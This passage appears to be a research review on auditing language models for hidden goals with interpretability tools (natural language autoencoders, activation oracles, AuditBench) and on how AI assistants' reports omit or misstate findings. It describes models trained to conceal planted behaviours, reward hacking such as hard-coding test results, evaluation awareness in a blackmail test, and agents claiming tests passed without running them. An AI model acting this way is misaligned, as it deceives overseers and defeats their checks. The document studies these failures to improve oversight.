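The case for NLAs depends mostly on findings that researchers confirmed by other means. In one of Anthropic's audits, Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, which might lead an auditor to suspect deception. The NLA descriptions suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that answer.

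Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for "ends with 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and at the answer it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92", which matched the tool's output. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't test their interpretation of the deception references.

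In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model began to write in it, and in one transcript before any obvious cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. Using the descriptions to form a hypothesis that is easy to check, as the researchers did here, is safer than treating a sentence from a description as a finding.

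Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes accordingly. To get the direction from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the rhyming experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two activations. But the edited text contained "mouse", so the direction might simply have promoted that word.

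A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token and added the resulting direction to the model's activation at that token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did, even though the edit had not introduced the word "odd". The original behaviour was brittle and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public service. The result also shows only that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model in the expected way, not that the rest of the description was true.

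In the audit of the Haiku model with the planted secret, assistants with an NLA and no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers. Assistants without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. At least 85% of the audits with an NLA still failed. The NLA mainly helped assistants connect a behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

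The researchers also had an advantage most auditors would lack, because they trained this NLA at the layer where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer often included individual biases but not reward models.

### Awareness that a sample of 50 tokens missed

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from a model's response, had the NLA describe each, and marked the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Their automatic grader agreed with human judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions.

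By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of tests of destructive behaviour while coding, although it never mentioned a test in the latter. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic, though several of those differences were within noise. These results support comparing rates between tests, but they don't show that a rate of 20% corresponds to a 20% belief. The choice of 50 tokens is also arbitrary.

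Sampling tokens can miss brief signs that a model suspects it is being tested. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In some responses, it wrote that the situation might be a test. The NLA measure found this awareness in fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the remark took up only a few of them. Suppose 40 of 4,000 tokens would reveal awareness. A random sample of 50 would miss all of them with probability of about 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%.

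Denser sampling would only partly solve this, because descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not express awareness either. An assistant that reports "no evaluation awareness in the NLA output" may therefore be wrong about a model that wrote in plain English that it suspected an evaluation. The omission occurs before the assistant selects anything to report.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* looks for signals that need less compute than an NLA and could show where to run one. Judging the candidates first required describing every position in the transcripts, which took 4.7 million descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation over a stretch of text. When a model invented a result because its tool was broken, descriptions of wider stretches revealed the invention more often, until the stretches extended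 beyond the invented passage. For a model hiding a secret word, every increase in width made the word harder to recover, because it showed up mainly at the start of the reply. An auditor who doesn't know what the model is hiding therefore can't know the best width in advance.

### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle lets an auditor ask about a particular property instead of hoping that a description will mention it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built these oracles by training language models on about a million examples. The examples were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the activation. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the target model's activation to the oracle's own,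 as in steering with a strength of 1.

In tests on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best alternative that used the model's internals. On models that followed hidden encoded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Asking the oracle one question replaced the elaborate procedures that earlier methods had needed.

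An auditor's question can also cue the answer. If the auditor asks whether the model represented the user as Russian, an oracle that finds nothing relevant in the activation can still give a plausible answer. An NLA isn't asked a question, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to what it mentions. In their own experiments with oracles, simple rewording of the questions shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One version was "Why did the assistant answer with this?", and the other, whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern, already contained a hypothesis. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The oracles had a narrow training set, which probably made both the sensitivity to wording and the invention worse.

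When an AI assistant writes the questions about a model's activations, its own guess becomes part of the evidence. An assistant that suspects the model has a hidden goal may ask about that goal, receive a fluent confirmation and cite that answer. An auditor needs to see the exact question to judge the answer.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that the oracles released for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and hallucinated confidently when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes had another explanation, which they call *text inversion*. An oracle is trained mostly to predict words near an activation, so it can reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, without conveying anything deeper about the model's state. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better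 Activation Oracles*, also see problems in the usual training data, and propose better conversational examples and the use of activations from several layers and positions.

If the oracle's confidence were reliable, an auditor could use it to discount bad answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of estimating that confidence, using four oracles and 6,000 secret-word questions for each method. It reports calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and *separation*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A separation of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the four oracles.

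| Source of the confidence | Accuracy of the answers | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Ask 20 times and count the most common answer | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability the oracle gave to the words of its answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" for confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
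| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence score an oracle writes is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. One oracle wrote "100" for almost every answer, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. An assistant that repeats such a score in its report gives auditors false precision. Scoring a list of candidate answers works best, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list. Torrielli and colleagues then recommend repeating the question and reading the answers with the most agreement first. Low agreement can expose random guessing, but an oracle with a consistent bias would also produce answers that agree.

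Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret" or "password" instead, often taking the word from the question, as expected if questions act as cues. When the researchers made them choose from the list on those same samples, the oracles picked the right word in a third to a half of cases, so the activations evidently contained information that was missing from the first answers. These results cover only single-word secrets, and confidence may behave differently for a claim such as "the model intends to please the grader".

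### Whose knowledge the description contains

Even a fluent, correct description of an activation might tell an auditor nothing new about the target model. The model that writes the description might reconstruct the input from the activation, then answer using that input and its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information *privileged* if someone can obtain it by inspecting the target model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested two older methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), on models with about 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, and activation oracles build on it.

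The first control left out the activations. Earlier studies had asked questions such as which currency is used in a country named in the target model's input. On Llama 3.1, LIT answered 64% correctly on average, and the same model given only the input text and the question also scored 64%. On Ministral, the text-only version did better, with 68% against LIT's 61%. Patchscopes scored well below both LIT and the text-only version. A good score on these questions therefore can't show that a method reads information from the activations that a model couldn't get from the input text.

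For the second control, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. When given activations from every token, this two-step method beat LIT on four of six question types. The activations contained enough of the input that a describing model could succeed just by reconstructing the text.

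In the third control, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, which gave each person's country, favourite food and other attributes. The describing model never saw these biographies. When the attributes fitted common associations with the names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%, and the describing model's answers matched the original associations better than they matched what the target had learned. With wholly invented attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

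Finally, they reversed the situation by teaching the describing model, but not the target, about an invented world. A faithful description would have contained nothing about that world. LIT still gave the invented "correct" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Luck accounts for part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the describing model could choose among them only because it had learned them itself. An auditor who read its answers would have attributed the describing model's knowledge to the target.

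Li and colleagues did not test NLAs in these experiments, and much of the evidence for NLAs does not answer their objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their quantitative tests. In the Haiku audit, the prompts did not mention the invented Oxford study, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the target and could have described the study from memory. Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the later-layer NLAs did not bring up reward models, and descriptions drawn from memory should not depend so much on which activation the verbaliser receives.

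Tests with secret words give stronger evidence that these tools can convey information the input doesn't contain, at least when that information is one ordinary word and the target is a variant of the model the tool was built for. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had an NLA describe the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the original model. For most of the secret-keeping models, the description revealed the word. The four oracles in Torrielli and colleagues' tests also had to identify which of 20 words was the secret from the activations alone. Guessing would have been right about one time in 20, and all four did much better.

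Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations contained knowledge that the model did not express in an ordinary answer. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a stronger model can get most of this information without the descriptions. An auditor with a strong assistant should have it read the transcript first, and then see what the descriptions add.

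Bazzani and Mossing had less success with the reasons for a model's behaviour. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If the model answered wrongly, the task was to tell from a description of its activations whether the misleading mark had caused the error. The researchers could check this because they had also asked the question without the mark. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training iterations, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. The prompt-editing experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, in which activation tools gave no advantage over the transcript, are consistent with this. A description may therefore correctly name a secret that the target has stored but still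 explain the target's behaviour poorly.

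## Findings lost in search, interpretation and summary

Even when a tool correctly describes a model's secret, the auditor learns of it only if the assistant finds the description, understands it and passes it on. The assistant may never retrieve the description, for example because it looked at other tokens. It may retrieve the description but miss it, for example when a tool returns hundreds of lines and the assistant reads only some of them. It may read the description without understanding it, or understand it but leave it out of the report.

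Suppose an assistant looks up 90% of the important findings, reads 70% of those it looks up, understands 60% of those it reads, and reports 90% of those it understands. Its coverage, the share of important findings that reach the auditor, is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 34%, even though no single step loses more than 40%. If the assistant understood 90% of what it read, coverage would rise to 51%, whereas reporting everything it understood would raise it only to 38%. Multiplying the rates works only if each is measured on the findings that survived the previous step.

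These rates are invented for illustration. AuditBench provides evidence about searching, reading and understanding, and studies of AI-written summaries provide evidence about what those summaries leave out.

### What AuditBench measured

Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They combined 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching the model to conceal them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, need a trigger. To plant a behaviour, the team trained the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. To teach concealment, they either trained the model on replies that another model had rewritten to remove confessions, or used a method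 called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one other tool. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, and then submitted ten guesses. A grading model counted the run as a success if any guess identified the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 settings had 896 runs, 16 per target.

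| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of ready-made transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |

Prefilling forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside any conversation. In the batch versions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the agent.

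Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easier targets. On models trained on invented documents with the simpler concealment method, the five tools of this kind raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, success stayed at about 34%. With KTO, these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest targets, which combined conversations with KTO, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these groups a real model with a hidden goal would resemble.

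### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce good evidence without making the agent that uses it more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. They measured the quality of the evidence separately, without an investigation. In one test, Haiku 4.5 made its ten guesses using only a tool's output, given in a single prompt. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the planted behaviour and judged whether each piece of output pointed to it. This is easier than auditing, because the judge knows what to look for.

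The gap arises partly because agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. The batch version reliably revealed some behaviours that appeared in only about 15% of runs when the agent had to operate the tool itself. When prefilling, agents often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

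Noisy tools also distract agents. Models steered towards honesty often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating them. Honesty steering lowered success by 11 points on models trained on invented documents with the simpler concealment method.

The third cause is that agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The SAE results included a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Another target becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Transcript summaries described this growing enthusiasm in plain English, but agents still mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling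 users what they want to hear. An auditor briefed by such an agent would hear about sycophancy instead of the growing enthusiasm.

Evidence from a model's internals did help in some cases. For example, SAE features helped agents uncover a model's resistance to AI regulation. On the version trained on invented documents with the simpler concealment method, the agent found this resistance in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. It succeeded in 14 of 16 with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 each with prefilling and with text completion in batches, neither of which requires access to activations. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the SAE might help less with an unfamiliar model.

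The developers also had to shorten the tools' output before an agent could use it. The SAE tool started with the 50 strongest features at each token. Haiku 4.5 then removed features about syntax and discarded tokens whose remaining features didn't share a theme. This filtering makes the list readable, but it could discard a single informative feature among unrelated ones before the agent looks anything up.

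### When summaries replace investigation

The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it was given ready-made transcripts, which is the result most relevant to an auditor who works from an assistant's report. The transcripts came from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model holds long conversations with a target and another, the judge, scores them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios three times on each target and kept the 50 conversations that the judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could read a summary of each, open any full transcript, and still chat with the target.

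Two large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the average. In 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, agents identified a tendency to defer to users even when the users are wrong. With the summaries, they identified it in 41. But for a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals, successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

Agents that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agents used their probes to test ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without summaries almost never raised. The token budget can't fully explain the drop in probing, because reading the summaries didn't count against it, although writing about them did. It seems more likely that the agents relied on the summaries instead of exploring for themselves.

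Sheshadri and colleagues partly blame the scenarios, which mostly offered the target chances for high-stakes sabotage and weren't designed to reveal these behaviours. Better scenarios might have raised the success rate, but the agents also had full access to the target and mostly didn't use it. A human auditor given 50 neat summaries might do the same, though AuditBench did not test this.

### What AuditBench does not show

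The AuditBench agent submits guesses to a grader rather than briefing a person. A run succeeds if one of the ten guesses is right, but an auditor given the same list would have nine wrong leads and no indication of which guess to trust. Because it has ten guesses to make, the agent also has little reason to leave out something it suspects. The benchmark therefore provides much more evidence about findings that agents miss or misunderstand than about findings they understand but omit.

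Every target model has a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for sound models. Some apparent failures may be real discoveries, because the researchers did not remove Llama's existing quirks. The investigator was a small, inexpensive model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a model with one planted behaviour may be easier to audit than one whose flaws developed during ordinary training.

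### How much AI-written summaries leave out

Most measurements of omission in AI summaries come from medicine, where a doctor can read the full record and judge what is missing. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had two early OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarise 100 emergency visits. Fewer of GPT-4's summaries contained an inaccuracy (10%, against 36% for GPT-3.5) or an invented detail (42% against 64%), but almost as many omitted relevant information (47% against 50%). GPT-4's summaries were about a third shorter, which may partly explain why omissions barely fell. Both models are now obsolete, but auditors shouldn't assume that an assistant that invents less also omits less.

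Doctors who used a chart-summary tool at a Californian hospital system also complained more often about missing information than invented information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries, and reviewers counted 46 remarks about missing information and five about invented or wrong information. Another 27 concerned technical limits. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, so it sometimes never read part of the chart. Current models can read far more, but a larger limit wouldn't have prevented every omission. One summary omitted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although the tool had read this in a note. These counts come from volunteered comments, so they aren't error rates, and they exclude any omissions the physicians didn't notice.

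Reviewers find more omissions when something points them to likely ones. The method in *OmitEHR* selected ten candidate omissions for each of 25 hospital summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 when a language model chose the candidates by judging which facts were important. Neither number is a complete count of omissions, because the clinicians reviewed only ten candidates per summary from each method.

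Other studies give much lower figures, partly because they count differently. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial products wrote from medical consultations. They found omissions in 15.4% of notes, after two AI reviewers had tried to refute every suspected error. When the same model re-reviewed a sample of the suspected errors of all kinds under a more lenient instruction, the share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a developer states that its assistant omits findings from 15% of reports, an auditor needs to know how strict the count was.

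People also leave things out when they summarize. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* asked clinicians to rate AI-written and clinician-written summaries of simulated patient records. In 25 of 70 cases they rated the AI's summary higher, partly because it did not omit important information.

An auditor might ask another model whether a report is missing anything, but models are bad at answering this question directly. Fox, Markham and colleagues made pairs of medical notes that differed by a single error and had AI judges assess each note against the transcript (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). When the error was an added or altered fact, eight versions of the judge ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, the range was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

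Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Two methods of this kind flagged 25% and 37% of notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of complete notes. In an audit, listing the facts would require a model to interpret the interpretability evidence, and that model could miss the same findings as the assistant. Flags can still help a human reviewer. In a small trial in *CARE* (2026), automatic flags covered 56.7% of the true omissions, and all three clinicians also found more omissions themselves when they could see the flags.

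Medical records are written for people, and doctors at least partly agree on what matters in them. Neither is true of feature lists and patching results, so the medical rates can't serve as estimates for an audit. Summaries of scientific papers are a closer comparison in one respect, because the meaning of an experimental result depends on the conditions under which it holds. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models generalised more broadly than the originals even when asked to be accurate, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones.

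Working from condensed text may make this worse. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals. But an assistant that reads feature labels or transcript summaries also works from condensed text, and it can't restore a caveat that an earlier model removed.

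### What agents forget and leave out of their reports

A long audit can lose findings well before the final report. When an agent's working text nears the limit of what the model can read, the software usually asks the model to summarise its work so far, then replaces the original text with the summary, a process called *compaction*. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied it in agents that had to rebuild a computer program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary lost about one rule, and nearly two were missing by the tenth compaction, even though the summarising instruction explicitly asked for constraints to be kept. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per compaction, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

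In 44 real coding sessions, the first compaction after the user gave instructions lost 19% of them. It lost 6% of requirements about what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue the task. An auditor's request to "report any sign of concealment, even a weak one" is an instruction about how to work, and an assistant can finish an audit without it. Compaction might also lose an odd finding that doesn't fit the assistant's current hypothesis, though the experiments tested instructions and not findings. Much of the other lost information was recoverable because the agents had saved their work in files, so an assistant that saves its raw findings to a file should be less likely to lose them.

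*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of what the agents had done. Across 5,115 sessions, the messages referred to about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical message made four claims. The count gives every action equal weight, and most of the omissions are probably harmless, since few readers want a list of every file an agent opened.

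Some messages also claimed results that the log did not support. In one, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. An assistant could likewise report that it found no hidden goal after a search too limited to find one. Auditors can catch this by reading the log of tool calls, which shows what the assistant looked up, though not whether it understood the results.

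### What a clean report is worth

The value of a report that mentions no problem depends on how often the assistant would have reported one. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden problem before the audit, s the share of real problems that the assistant reports, and f the rate of false alarms on sound models. Then

P(problem | clean report) = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden problem, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of the 900 models without a problem, 855 get clean reports. If the assistant reports 40% of real problems, 60 models with a problem also get clean reports. A model with a clean report then has a 6.6% chance (60/915) of having a hidden problem, not far below the 10% chance before the audit. If the assistant reports 90% of real problems, only 10 models with a problem get clean reports, and the chance falls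 to 1.2% (10/865).

False alarms matter much less here. Raising their rate from 5% to 20% would only raise the 6.6% to 7.7%. They matter more when the assistant does report a problem. At a 5% false alarm rate, an assistant that reports 40% of real problems would be right in 40 of its 85 alarms.

If an assistant reported only 22.2% of problems, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest targets, there would still be an 8.3% chance of a problem after a clean report. This comparison is rough because AuditBench allows ten guesses. In the four-step example, where coverage is 34%, the chance would be 7.2% if each problem showed up in only one finding. If each problem showed up in three findings and the assistant lost each finding independently, it would report 71% of problems and the chance would fall to 3.3%. In practice, an assistant that misunderstands one of the findings may well misunderstand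 the others.

Repeating the audit has the same limitation. Two clean reports from independent assistants that each report 40% of problems would lower the chance to 4.2%. But if the assistants report half of all problems 80% of the time and never report the other half, their average is still 40%, and two clean reports leave a chance of 6.0%. AuditBench suggests that misses cluster in this way, since agents with chat alone found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the deference in only 17. A second audit with different tools may therefore add more than a repeat of the first.

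## Reports that cite internal evidence without relying on it

An assistant can cite an internal finding that played no part in its conclusion. Suppose an assistant reads a transcript in which the target flatters its user, decides that the target is sycophantic, and then searches the SAE output for something to cite. It finds an active feature labelled "praise". The feature is real and the label fits, but the conclusion did not depend on it, which makes it a *decorative citation*. The feature adds little evidence, because an assistant that searches thousands of features for support would probably have found some for a wrong conclusion too. Yet it looks to the auditor like a second reason to believe the report, independent of the transcript.

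A decorative citation has low evidence dependence, but this is hard to measure for a single record when several records show the same thing. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) addressed a similar problem in models' written reasoning, calling a step "decorative" if it has little effect on the answer. They altered the numbers in one step and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original answer, once with the earlier steps intact (a) and once with the earlier steps also altered (b). A step's score is ½(|a| + |b|). The second measurement detects steps that matter but seem to have little effect in the first because an earlier step contains the same information. On a set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less. The same pair of measurements should work for the records that a report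 cites.

Rewarding an assistant for correct conclusions may not discourage it from citing evidence it didn't use. Khan and Bhuyan, who made citations move by copying four words of an answer into an irrelevant passage, also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents cited detectably better than the original model, and one did worse on questions about web pages, where 5.9% of its citations moved, compared with 2.9% for the original. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is possible. The rewards never depended on the citations, so the agents weren't penalized for citing the wrong passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* used an earlier version of the test and moved up to 57% of citations in a model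 with 104 billion parameters, excluding answers that no longer contained the original statement.

### An experiment with evidence from the wrong case

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) studied how an AI assistant cites interpretability evidence when it writes audit reports on passages of AI policy. Yoo took 60 passages from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and governance documents. The target model, Gemma 2 2B, read each passage while interpretability tools recorded its internal activity. The assistant, Qwen 2.5 7B, then received the passage, a fixed set of instructions and a package of evidence. It had to quote the passage, cite entries from the package, and identify policy issues such as who owed which duty. The instructions called the passage the primary source of truth and told the assistant to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding.

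Yoo prepared ten versions of the evidence for each passage, which produced 600 reports. One version had no package at all, and five had the output of a single tool. The other four were the main comparison:

- The surface package contained up to five sentences from the passage, chosen because they used words such as "risk" or "compliance".
- The internal package contained SAE features with labels, logit-lens results, steering results, and short prose hypotheses written from the SAE labels.
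- The hybrid package contained both of these.
- The shuffled package was an internal package that belonged to a different passage. The assistant was not warned.

Five reviewers shared the checking. They wrote a reference answer for each passage before seeing any reports, then scored the 240 reports from these four versions on a scale of 1 to 5. Correctness meant agreement with the reference answer, grounding meant that the main claims were tied to the passage's text, and usefulness meant that the report would help an auditor notice the issue. Misuse meant that the report read too much into its evidence, cited too much of it or relied on irrelevant internal evidence.

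| Package | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with the internal package cited 10.13 entries on average, compared with 3.87 for the surface package. They were about as correct, but they were less well grounded for 53 of the 60 passages and less useful for 41. The internal evidence may not be the only cause, because these reports also lacked the helpful selection of sentences. Scoring the reports written from the passage alone would have separated the two effects, but reviewers did not score them.

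With the shuffled package, the assistant still cited 9.65 entries per report, so the number of citations is almost no guide to whether the evidence is relevant. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 shuffled reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. These reports were largely right about the policy but cited internal evidence from another case. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, required inspectors to keep what they learned confidential. In the shuffled report, the assistant identified this duty but supported it with evidence about transparency from a different passage.

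Swapping the package still lowered correctness from 4.60 to 3.63, so the cited evidence had some effect on the reports. Some picked up themes from the wrong evidence. One passage from the EU AI Act explains when a system does not count as high-risk, and adds that a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. With the swapped package, the report on this passage cited evidence about deployment, inferred a gap in risk assessment and missed part of the rule on profiling. The assistant seems to have based most of its conclusions on the passage but let irrelevant evidence distort others.

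All 60 shuffled reports scored 5 for misuse and all 60 surface reports scored 1, but the definition of misuse almost guarantees this, because surface packages contain no internal evidence and shuffled packages contain none that is relevant. The figure of 39 is therefore just the number of shuffled reports that scored 4 for correctness (none scored 5). In a check on 20 of the passages, two reviewers gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time, though they were within a point of each other 91% of the time. A different reviewer could easily have counted more or fewer than 39, so the low number of warnings is the more reliable result.

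An automatic check for invented citations would not have caught the problem, because the cited entries existed in the package. Human readers may not check citations closely. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in its answers. Citations raised trust even when the links were random, though relevant links raised it more. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. Professional auditors are presumably more careful than members of the public asking everyday questions, and Yoo did not test whether the shuffled reports would mislead them.

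### Readable labels and the patching check

The assistant preferred evidence that was easy to read. With the internal package, it cited 93.2% of the available SAE entries, 33.9% of the logit-lens entries and about 3% each of the steering results and prose hypotheses. Scarcity may explain part of the difference, since the citation counts (68 SAE, 232 logit-lens) imply that the 60 packages contained only about 73 SAE entries but more than 680 logit-lens entries. But the assistant cited SAE entries just as readily when they came from the wrong passage (95.9%). Labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" are general enough to look relevant to most policy texts.

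Grounding scores also depended on how the evidence was presented. In a smaller comparison on 20 passages, reports scored 3.15 when people had reviewed the SAE labels and the entries included context and caveats, but 1.25 with raw automatic labels and none of that context.

Yoo ran a separate patching experiment to see what in Gemma 2 2B affected its answers to policy questions. It used 60 short multiple-choice items, half about whether a text imposes a duty and half about who has authority. Each item came as a clean prompt and an altered one. Yoo copied an activation from the clean run into the altered run and calculated

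recovery = (m_patched − m_altered) ÷ (m_clean − m_altered)

where m is how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the alternative. A recovery of 1 means that the copied activation fully restored the original preference, and 0 means that it had no effect.

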